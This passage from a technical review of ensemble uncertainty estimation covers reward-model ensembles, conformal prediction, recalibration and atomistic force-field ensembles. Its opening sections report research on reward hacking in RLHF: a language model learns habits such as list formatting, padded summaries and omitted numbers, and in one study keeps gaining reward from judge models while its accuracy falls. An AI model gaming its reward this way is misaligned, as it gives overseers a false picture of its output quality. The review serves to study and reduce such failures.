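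*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles of five reward models. A much larger reward model with 7 billion parameters took the place of human judges, so the researchers could measure the "true" reward of any response. The five members started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the training data.

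For best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles raised the final true reward by about 30% over the average single reward model. When the researchers made 25% of the training labels wrong to imitate disagreement among people, the gain was about 75%. With these noisy labels, optimising the five models' mean reward eventually lowered the true reward. The worst-member rule and the variance penalty prevented this.

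Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Both conservative rules reduced overoptimisation, but stopping it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably. In Coste and colleagues' training runs with noisy labels, the variance among the five members grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the language model optimised the mean, but rose by only about 20% with the variance penalty. The variance penalty therefore kept the language model away from responses on which the members disagreed.

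### Different pretraining seeds

Coste and colleagues concluded that conservative optimisation "practically eliminates" overoptimisation in best-of-$n$ sampling, but this held less well with human preferences. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing factually accurate news summaries. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each into a reward model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size.

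The 25 models were almost equally accurate on data like the training data, but they disagreed much more about the responses that an optimiser selected. Given 16 responses to the same prompt, two models with different pretraining seeds ranked different ones first more than half the time on the Reddit and assistant tasks. Models with the same pretraining seed were more likely to overestimate the same response.

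The researchers could therefore compare two kinds of five-member ensemble. The table gives results for their largest reward models on the Reddit task, with the members' scores averaged. The win rate is the share of prompts on which an even larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than one from the original language model.

| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
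| Five fine-tuning seeds, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

Varying the pretraining seed gave more than twice the improvement of varying only the fine-tuning seed. Members that share their pretraining are not fully independent, so this result supports the original recipe of training each member separately, although pretraining takes far more computation than fine-tuning. The advantage of separate pretraining was small on factual summaries, where every reward model gave high scores to very short outputs.

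During reinforcement learning, the predicted reward sometimes rose while the larger model's estimate of the true reward fell. This happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds. But the larger model had been trained on the same preference data as the members, so it could share their errors. A separate language model that had not been trained on those data detected more reward hacking.

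Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that the ensembles had failed to prevent:

- **Assistant:** About half the answers became lists, compared with roughly 8% in the human preference data.
- **Reddit summaries:** Their length doubled, and they copied longer passages from the original post.
- **Factual summaries:** They became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary that claims less has fewer opportunities to be wrong.

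All five members rewarded these habits, even in the ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds. The worst-member rule generally did worse than the other ways of combining the members, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. One would expect this if the members share most of their remaining errors.

Both studies found that ensembles help, and differences in their set-ups probably explain much of the difference in how much they help. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, a neural network defined the true reward. If that network scored long answers too highly, those answers counted as good, and an ensemble member that also scored them highly was not making an error. With human preference data, every member can learn a tendency, such as favouring long answers, that goes well beyond what people want.

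### Later work on reward ensembles

Research from 2024 to 2026 has mostly reduced the computing resources these ensembles need and explained when they work. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used one network with three small output sections and found that it did about as well as three separate reward models in reinforcement learning. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which adding small trainable parts throughout a shared network protected better against reward hacking than adding only separate output layers. Neither result shows that such ensembles would catch errors that even separately pretrained members share.

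*RewardUQ* (2026) compared common ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. Model size and the starting network mattered more than the choice of method. The results suggest that most earlier studies, which started from general-purpose language models, would have done better with models already tuned to predict rewards. *RewardUQ* also counts how often a model scores the wrong response higher when the two responses' uncertainty intervals do not overlap. This count of confident mistakes is closer to a measure of tail failures than most scores in this field.

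*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for ensembles. If a reward model is close to the true reward on average, the improvement a language model gains by optimising it carries over to the true reward. Averaging several reward models can bring the result closer to the true reward, but it does not remove errors that the models share.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows this limit on a task with right answers. A language model learned to solve school mathematics problems, with several other models judging its solutions. The combined reward was smoother than with a single judge, and accuracy rose at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, just as it had when the model judged itself. The model had found patterns of reasoning that most judges approved even though the solutions were wrong. A worst-member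 rule might have rejected some of these solutions, since some judges may not have approved them.

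## Trials of remedies for tail failures

Some remedies correct the ensemble's uncertainty estimates after training, while others change the ensemble so that its members disagree more where they are wrong. Average scores can hide severe errors, so the most direct test of a remedy would count those errors before and after applying it.

### One factor for every prediction

If an ensemble's uncertainties are too small on average, the simplest correction is to multiply them all by a constant $\alpha$. The usual choice is the value that minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on $n$ held-out cases. Schäfer, Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble*, give the solution:

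$$\alpha^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{E_i^2}{\sigma_i^2},$$

where $E_i$ is the error and $\sigma_i$ the stated standard deviation. This is the mean squared z-score, so the correction makes that average exactly 1 on the held-out data. *A deep learning model for chemical shieldings in molecular organic solids* (2025) uses such a factor for an ensemble that predicts how atoms respond to a magnetic field. It also moves each member's prediction away from or towards the mean by the same factor, so that users can feed the members' predictions into further calculations.

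A constant factor divides every z-score by the same number, so a severe error stays just as extreme relative to the ordinary ones. Model B, the earlier invented example with ten errors of 20 among 10,000 predictions, already has a mean squared z-score of 1, so the formula gives $\alpha = 1$ and leaves its intervals unchanged. A few extreme errors can also distort the factor. In Pernot's data on elastic properties, five outliers raised the mean squared z-score to about 820, and a factor fitted to those data would make every interval 29 times as wide. If the held-out data contain no such errors, the factor does not reflect them.

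On the Canadian rivers, no constant works even for ordinary overconfidence. The errors varied 2.1 times as much as the spread implied in the lowest tenth of predicted flows, 4.3 times in the highest tenth, and 17.9 times on days above the historical record. Multiplying the spread by 2.1 would correct the lowest tenth but leave a factor of 2.0 in the highest tenth and 8.5 on the record days. Multiplying it by 17.9 would make the intervals in the lowest tenth 8.5 times too wide. (Part of the 17.9 may come from selecting days by outcome.)

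Gallant and Wilson give a general argument. In their data, the standard deviation of the errors grew as the spread $s$ to the power 1.30, with a 95% interval of 1.20 to 1.41. After multiplication by any constant $c$, the ratio of error to stated uncertainty is therefore

$$\frac{\text{error}}{c\,s} \propto s^{0.30}.$$

It doubles whenever the spread becomes ten times as large, whatever the value of $c$.

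### Factors that depend on the input

The natural next step is to let the correction vary, either by calculating a separate $\alpha$ for each tenth of predicted flows or by replacing the spread with $a\,s^{1.30}$ and fitting only $a$. Gallant and Wilson recommend a correction that depends on flow but have not yet tested one. The power law may not hold in the highest tenth, which they left out of the fit, because the factor there was no larger than in the ninth.

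A separate factor for each group of predicted flows would correct the spread on average within that group, but not for the record floods. No factor would exceed 4.4, so errors on the record days would still vary at least four times as much as the corrected spread implied. The predicted flow was probably ordinary on some of those days, so a correction based on it would treat them as ordinary days.

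Sometimes the input itself shows which factor a prediction needs. Schäfer and colleagues trained an ensemble for an ionic liquid, a salt that is liquid at moderate temperatures. After they fitted a separate factor for the forces, the uncertainties were still much too small for boron and fluorine atoms and about right for the others. No single number can correct both groups, but a separate factor for each element might have helped. (They changed the training instead.)

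A more flexible formula does not necessarily help if its only input is the predicted variance. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) used isotonic regression, as Tolloso and colleagues did for MACE, to recalibrate several networks that predict a variance. This was not significantly better than multiplying all variances by one constant. The paper's own method trains a new variance model on the finished main network's internal representation of the input, so, unlike isotonic regression, it can distinguish two inputs that had the same predicted variance. On every dataset except the one on song release years, its NLL was at least as good as that of networks trained to predict the mean and variance together, and often better.

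All these corrections rely on held-out cases that resemble later inputs. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that recalibrating a model after training improves its calibration on familiar data but does not by itself make it robust to unfamiliar data. The correction for MACE failed in this way at higher energies.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the assumption of Gaussian errors with a count of past errors. It works with any model, and in its simplest form it needs no retraining. For a deep ensemble, the user chooses an acceptable miss rate $\delta$, such as 5%, and proceeds as follows:

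1. Set aside $n$ cases that play no part in training.
2. For each one, divide the absolute error by the ensemble's standard deviation to get a score, $s_i = |y_i - \mu_*(x_i)| / \sigma_*(x_i)$.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest, and let $q$ be the one at position $(n+1)(1-\delta)$, rounded up.
4. For a new input $x$, give the interval $\mu_*(x) \pm q\,\sigma_*(x)$.

With 99 held-out cases and a miss rate of 5%, $q$ is the 95th smallest score. The five networks in the running example have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.57, so if $q$ is 3.4, their interval runs from about 8 to 12.

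The method guarantees that the interval contains the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that the new case and the held-out cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among all the scores, so it is one of the 95 smallest with probability 95%. The guarantee holds even if the ensemble is inaccurate or its uncertainties are miscalibrated, though a poor ensemble will produce wide intervals.

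The guarantee does not limit how far the remaining 5% of outcomes can fall outside a 95% interval. In the example, the four largest scores do not affect $q$, so every interval would be the same whether those scores were 5 or 5,000. The true value of 14 in the running example is still 2 units outside the interval.

A smaller miss rate makes the guarantee cover more of the tail, but it requires more data. An interval meant to cover 99.9% of outcomes requires at least 999 held-out cases, and with exactly 999, $q$ is the largest score among them. With fewer cases, the interval is infinitely wide.

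The guarantee is also an average over all inputs. If floods occur on 3% of days, intervals that miss every flood and hardly any other day can still have 95% coverage. Users can apply the method separately to groups they can identify in advance, such as snow-fed rivers or warm days. Each group then gets its own guarantee, and a 95% interval needs at least 19 held-out cases per group. This doesn't work for groups defined by the outcome, because nobody knows beforehand which days will have floods.

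Distribution shift makes the cases non-exchangeable, so the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the scores follow a Gaussian and the intervals cover exactly 95% of familiar outcomes. If errors on new data are twice as large relative to the stated standard deviation, coverage falls to 67%. The method does not reveal this drop until someone observes the true values.

### Recalibration tested on outside patients

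In *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift*, Moulaeifard, Bench and colleagues (2026) tested three corrections on full and spread-only ensembles of five networks. The networks estimate blood pressure from how much light passes through or reflects off a person's skin as the pulse changes the volume of blood. The researchers trained them on recordings from 1,158 patients and fitted the corrections on 45 others. They tested the ensembles on patients from the same source and on four outside datasets.

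They scored the intervals with the Winkler score, which is an interval's width plus a penalty if the interval misses the true value. Lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the size of the miss, so a miss of 10 units adds 400. Unlike coverage, this score reflects how severe a miss is. The summary figures average the scores for intervals of one and two standard deviations.

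For systolic pressure (the upper reading), the full deep ensemble did well with conformal prediction:

| Test data | Average absolute error (mmHg) | Score after one-factor rescaling | Score after conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | 12.3 | 62.4 | 62.2 |
| UCI (10,793 people) | 19.1 | 108.8 | 106.4 |
| PPGBP (218 people) | 16.8 | 90.4 | 89.1 |

Both the scores and the predictions are worse on outside data. For perfectly calibrated Gaussian errors of constant size, the summary score would be just under five times the average absolute error. With conformal prediction, it was 5.0 times the error on patients from the same source, 5.6 times on UCI and 5.3 times on PPGBP. The correction therefore carried over quite well, even though the exchangeability assumption did not hold. The uncorrected ensemble had scored 99.6 on PPGBP.

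The same corrections could make a spread-only ensemble much worse. On PPGBP, its uncorrected score was 99.1, about as good as the full ensemble's, but one-factor rescaling and conformal prediction became unstable, probably because the spread grew too fast for a correction fitted on familiar patients. The full ensemble's spread was 2.7 times as large on PPGBP as on familiar patients (10.7 versus 4.0 mmHg), while its average error was only 1.4 times as large. If the spread-only ensemble behaved similarly, a factor that was right for familiar patients would have been about twice as large as needed for the new ones. On the rivers, the spread grew more slowly than the error, so a fixed correction can leave the predicted uncertainty too large in one application and too small in another.

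Averages over hundreds or thousands of recordings cannot show how many severe misses remained. The corrections used 16,200 recordings from 45 patients. Because recordings from the same person resemble each other, they provided much less independent evidence than 16,200 recordings from different people would have.

### Eleven atomistic models

None of these corrections makes the members disagree where they previously agreed, but building the ensemble from different kinds of model might. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models*, combined eleven interatomic potentials that other groups had already trained. These potentials cover most chemical elements, and reusing them also takes far less computing than training several copies of one.

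For each arrangement of atoms, Liu and colleagues find each model's largest deviation from the average force and combine these deviations:

$$U = \sqrt{\sum_k w_k \left(\max_j \lVert F_{jk} - \bar{F}_j \rVert\right)^2}$$

Here $F_{jk}$ is the force on atom $j$ according to model $k$, and $\bar{F}_j$ is the models' average. The weights $w_k$ add up to 1 and are larger for more accurate models. Taking the largest deviation among the atoms, instead of the average, keeps hundreds of well-predicted atoms from masking a single badly predicted one.

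They compared $U$ with the force errors on more than a million test structures from OMat24, a collection of quantum-mechanical calculations for inorganic materials. The rank correlation was 0.87, and $U$ was roughly the same size as the error without rescaling. They conclude that predictions with low uncertainty "almost never produce large errors".

Their evidence for this is a plot of point density, with no count of severe misses. They say the errors at a given $U$ vary by less than a factor of ten, so some errors could still be several times the stated uncertainty. "Almost never" is also imprecise in a test this large, because a rate of one in 10,000 would mean about a hundred such structures.

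A comparison with a single model, Orb, gives better evidence about the tail. Orb has an extra output that estimates its confidence, and this had the same rank correlation with the error as the ensemble's $U$, 0.87. But some structures to which Orb gave moderate confidence had errors above 10 electronvolts per ångström, which is catastrophic for a simulation. When Liu and colleagues discarded the 20% of structures with the highest $U$, the ensemble's root mean squared force error on the rest was below 0.06. They had to discard about 60% of the structures to get the same accuracy from Orb.

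Two features of the OMat24 test favour the ensemble. Liu and colleagues chose the weights and the number of models using the same test structures, although this probably made little difference with so many structures and so few choices. More importantly, the models are less independent than their number implies. Ten of the eleven have names ending in "omat", which suggests that they learned from OMat24 training data. The models also come from only five architecture families, with four versions of Orb and three of SevenNet.

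Liu and colleagues therefore also tested $U$ on about 378,000 structures from 25 other datasets, including surfaces, liquids and small clusters that OMat24 leaves out. The rank correlation between uncertainty and error was between 0.82 and 0.92 for the three broad classes of material. For an alloy of tungsten, tantalum, chromium and vanadium, discarding fewer than 5% of the structures reduced the root mean squared error from 10 to below 0.1, so the worst errors must have had high uncertainties. Uncertainty and error were less closely related for carbon.

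The ensemble systematically underestimated the error for iron, cobalt and niobium. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the test calculations ignoring the magnetic effects of electron spin, which the training calculations included. This explanation is plausible for iron and cobalt but less convincing for niobium, which is not ferromagnetic. In either case, models trained on similar calculations can make similar predictions that differ from a reference calculated with other methods.

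Liu and colleagues did not compare their mixed ensemble with eleven networks of one architecture that differ only in their seeds. They cite MatterSim, a project that used five such networks and systematically underestimated its errors, but on different data. Their results show that a mixed ensemble can give good warnings across many materials, but not how much of this is due to the mixture.

### Other ways to make members differ

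A less resource-intensive way to vary the members is to change their hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the penalty on large weights. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) reports that Wenzel and colleagues (2020) combined networks with different hyperparameters and different random starts, and found better robustness and uncertainty estimates than with random starts alone. They tried settings at random and added the networks that most improved the ensemble on the validation data, where severe errors may be too rare to influence the choice. The members also still learn from the same examples and inputs.

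Randomised prior functions create disagreement more deliberately. Each member's prediction is the sum of a trained network and a random network that never changes:

$$\mu_m(x) = f_m(x) + \beta\,p_m(x)$$

Near the training examples, $f_m$ learns to cancel $p_m$, so the members agree. Far from them, $f_m$ has no examples to learn this from, and the differences between the random networks can remain. Suppose those networks add a standard deviation of 3 at the input where the five members of the running example predict about 10 and the truth is 14. The expected spread (variance) of the members' predictions rises from 0.08 to about 7.3, so an error of 4 is only about 1.5 times the ensemble's stated standard deviation.

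Kahle and Zipoli's two-atom test supports the idea behind this method, because networks sampled with a very broad prior disagreed where networks from ordinary training runs had made similar errors. But the user chooses $\beta$, which determines much of the uncertainty far from the data. The method also can't expose an error near the training examples, because each member learns to cancel its random part there.

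Repulsive ensembles push the members apart during training whenever they become too similar. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) cites D'Angelo and colleagues (2021) as showing that this training, which takes more compute, can bring the members closer to a meaningful Bayesian distribution. Since networks with very different parameters can compute the same function, pushing the parameters apart may not change any predictions. Pushing the predictions apart avoids this problem, but the members then need to differ at the right inputs. Abe and colleagues' reward for disagreement usually failed to achieve this in large classifiers.

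### Heavier tails than a Gaussian

Another remedy keeps the ensemble and changes the distribution that each member predicts. A Gaussian treats an error of seven standard deviations as practically impossible. Student's t distribution has much heavier tails. Its density is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\left(1 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\nu\tau^2}\right)^{-(\nu+1)/2},$$

where $\tau$ sets the width and a smaller $\nu$ makes the tails heavier. If $\nu$ is 4 and the standard deviation is 0.57, as in the running example, an error of at least 4 in either direction has a probability of about one in 1,700, instead of a few in a trillion. The NLL for a true value of 14 falls from 24.6 to 8.2.

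The errors of Young and Keshav's neural process for forest biomass suggest that a t distribution can be realistic. About 79% of the errors were within one stated standard deviation and 98.0% within three. A t distribution with $\nu = 4$ puts 77% and 98.7% within these limits, which is closer than a Gaussian. This compares the shapes of the distributions and does not test the remedy, but it shows how a t distribution can describe both cautious ordinary intervals and frequent large errors.

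The change makes severe errors less surprising but does not show which predictions will have them. In the running example, the 90% interval narrows slightly, from 9.06–10.94 to 9.13–10.87, so someone who sees only the interval gets no additional warning. The change does give a much more cautious estimate of the probability of an extreme outcome, such as a flood above the top of a dam.

Heavy tails also change what the network learns. With a Gaussian of fixed width, an error of 20 pulls the predicted mean ten times as hard as an error of 2, but with a t distribution with $\nu = 4$ and $\tau = 1$, it pulls only a fifth as hard. This protects training from faulty measurements, but if the extreme values are real floods, the network may learn less from the cases that matter most.

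### Tuning the members together

Users usually choose each network's training time and calibration based on that network's own results. Fredsgaard and Schmidt tested whether using the ensemble's results works better. Joint early stopping ends training for all members when their averaged prediction stops improving on validation data. Individual members may by then have overfit their training examples, but this can still help the average if their errors differ. Joint temperature scaling gives all members the same temperature, the one that produces the best averaged prediction.

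Evaluating an ensemble fairly requires validation examples that none of its members has trained on, which leaves fewer examples for training. Fredsgaard and Schmidt propose a compromise in which the members' held-out sets partly overlap. A subset of the members can then make a joint prediction for each held-out example, while every example still helps train some members.

The comparison covered images, graphs, tables and text. Joint tuning generally matched or improved on individual tuning. The benefit varied widely in size and was clearest for early stopping and temperature scaling. The measures were accuracy, likelihood and calibration, so the results concern average performance.

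Joint temperature scaling performed about as well as Rahaman and Thiery's pool-then-calibrate method and has the same weakness, because a temperature below 1 also makes the ensemble more confident in mistakes its members share. Longer training may also be risky in regression, because the learned variances in the MACE experiments shrank with the training errors. Joint early stopping would detect this problem if it appeared in the validation data, but not if it affected only unfamiliar inputs.

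### Shallow ensembles trained together

The members of a shallow ensemble share one network and have separate last layers. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* calls it unrealistic to keep more than a few complete sets of parameters in memory when each set has billions of values. Sharing most of the parameters avoids this problem, but it also limits how far the members can disagree, which contributed to the overconfidence of the walking-robot simulator.

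Schäfer and colleagues use a training loss that could compensate for this. They train all the last layers together and put the members' mean and variance directly into the Gaussian NLL. If the members agree closely on a training structure but their mean is wrong, the loss is high, so training either corrects the mean or pushes the members apart. In an ordinary deep ensemble, the loss doesn't connect the spread to the error.

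They compared this method with a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the parameters of a trained network's last layer. The table gives results for predicted energies. A score of 0% is no better than stating the same uncertainty for every prediction, and 100% means each stated uncertainty equals the actual error.

| Method | Ionic liquid | Amorphous carbon | Barium titanate |
|---|---|---|---|
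| Laplace approximation | −77.5% | −16.4% | 41.5% |
| Laplace, then retraining of the last layers | −137.6% | 3.0% | 14.8% |
| Laplace, then retraining of the whole network | 65.6% | 9.0% | 5.4% |
| Shallow ensemble trained from the start | 64.8% | 31.7% | 73.8% |

For the ionic liquid, the Laplace approximation gave low uncertainties to a group of structures with errors above 50 meV per atom. These structures had very low densities, but the trained network represented them internally in almost the same way as ordinary structures. Retraining only the last layers could not separate the two groups. When the researchers retrained the whole network with the new loss, the overconfident group disappeared from their plot.

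This is encouraging, but the overconfident group came from a Laplace approximation, not a deep ensemble with different seeds. Schäfer and colleagues had also reshuffled the data to remove a difference between the validation and test structures, so the training data probably included other structures with very low densities. Training with the new loss can only make the members disagree about kinds of input that occur in the training data. The remedy can also do harm, as it did for barium titanate, where retraining lowered the score from 41.5% to 5.4%.

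The method takes little extra computation for energies but much more for forces, because each member's forces need a separate calculation. With 32 members, each pass through the training data took about 3, 7 or 17 times as long as for a single model, depending on the architecture. Retraining an already trained model with the full loss took up to 96% less time than training from scratch, and calibration was almost as good.

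### Distance from the training data

Distance-based methods, which did well at detecting unfamiliar inputs in the benchmark tests, do not rely on disagreement. They usually compare the lists of numbers, $h$, with which a network represents a new input and the training examples. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h - \bar{h})^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \bar{h})},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average of the training examples and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary. Suppose the examples have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another. A new input one unit from the average then has a distance of 1 in the first direction but 10 in the second, where such a value is much more unusual.

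*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that a version of this distance performed best among the methods it tested for detecting unfamiliar images. One of the other methods was an ensemble of five ResNet-18 networks, which used the variance of their class probabilities as the warning signal. For interatomic potentials, Liu and colleagues cite studies in which distances between internal representations correlated strongly with errors, but they consider these distances hard to interpret and hard to apply to large datasets with many chemical elements.

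Turning a distance into an uncertainty requires relating it to the size of errors, which again requires held-out cases. Distance also doesn't help detect errors on familiar inputs where every network makes the same mistake. And it is useful only if the network represents unfamiliar inputs differently from familiar ones. *Don't Collapse Your Features* found that a training loss designed to pull each class's representations together made unfamiliar images harder to detect.

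The ionic liquid shows how this can produce a tail failure. The Laplace approximation states a variance of

$$\sigma^2 = \alpha^2\, h^\top (H + \eta^2 I)^{-1} h,$$

where $H$ is a matrix calculated from the training data and $\eta^2 I$ keeps the calculation stable. This is closely related to the Mahalanobis distance, since it gives a large variance to representations that point in directions rare in the training data. The network represented the low-density structures like ordinary ones, so their stated variance was small even though their errors were very large. Representations made of tanh units have a further limitation. Their values are bounded, so the distance can stop growing far from the training data, as the spread did for carbon.

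Measuring the input directly avoids both problems. In the crash study, checking the thickness of the first steel part would have flagged the three designs outside the stated range. Tolloso and colleagues' rule about the distance between atoms is equally simple, but it missed one catastrophic failure.
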